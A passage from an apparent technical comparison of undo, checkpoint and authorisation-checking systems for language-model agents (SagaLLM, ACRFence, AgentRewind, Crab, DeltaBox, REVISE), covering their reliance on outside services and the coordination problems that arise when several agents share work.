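- The software knows the full, finite list of possible calls before it checks an edit.
- The record correctly states which calls refer to the same action.

The last assumption is hard to meet with language models. Two records can contain the same calls and authorisations and still need opposite answers if the links between them differ. ACRFence would have a language model guess these links. The exact checker needs the workflow's developers to register them beforehand, which is more practical for a planned purchase than for an agent that decides its steps as it runs.

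The checker also relies on outside services to recognise repeated requests or answer queries about them, and to provide signed records of what they completed. It controls only what the agent may authorise, so it can't stop a service from carrying out the same request twice.

### Several agents at once

Few of these tests involve agents that share work.

| System | What it needs from outside services | Largest test with agents side by side |
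|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A way to cancel each action | None reported |
| ACRFence | A list of used approvals, and an answer when a reply went missing | None, because nobody had built it |
| AgentRewind | Nothing, but it leaves their changes in place | None, with one agent per task |
| Crab | Nothing, but it doesn't undo changes there | 96 separate sandboxes on one machine |
| DeltaBox | Nothing, but it doesn't undo changes there | 64 copies of one sandbox |
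| Exact check | Recognition of repeats or answers to queries, and signed records | The proofs cover calls that overlap an edit |

The sandboxes in the Crab and DeltaBox tests worked independently, so restoring one could not disturb another. In the code review, however, rewinding reviewer B could leave reviewer C with findings based on B's abandoned edits, as can happen when LangGraph reruns B. If B and C share a folder, restoring it to B's checkpoint would presumably also erase any edits C made after that checkpoint.

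*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* warns that compensation, or undoing one agent's actions, may also require coordination with the others. If one agent books a hotel and another books a restaurant beside it, cancelling the hotel may mean the restaurant is no longer near where the traveller is staying.

If another call changes the record before an edit takes effect, the exact checker discards its answer and has to check again. With a hundred busy agents under one policy, it might have to repeat the check many times before an edit goes through.

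Giving each agent its own copy of the code prevents most collisions between files, but it doesn't correct results that other agents have already used. REVISE, another system in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, recomputes only the work that a change invalidates. If B's findings changed, it could rerun check B and the report and keep the results for A and C. To do this, REVISE needs a record of which step used which result. A LangGraph developer specifies those links in the graph, but a Claude Code script doesn't.
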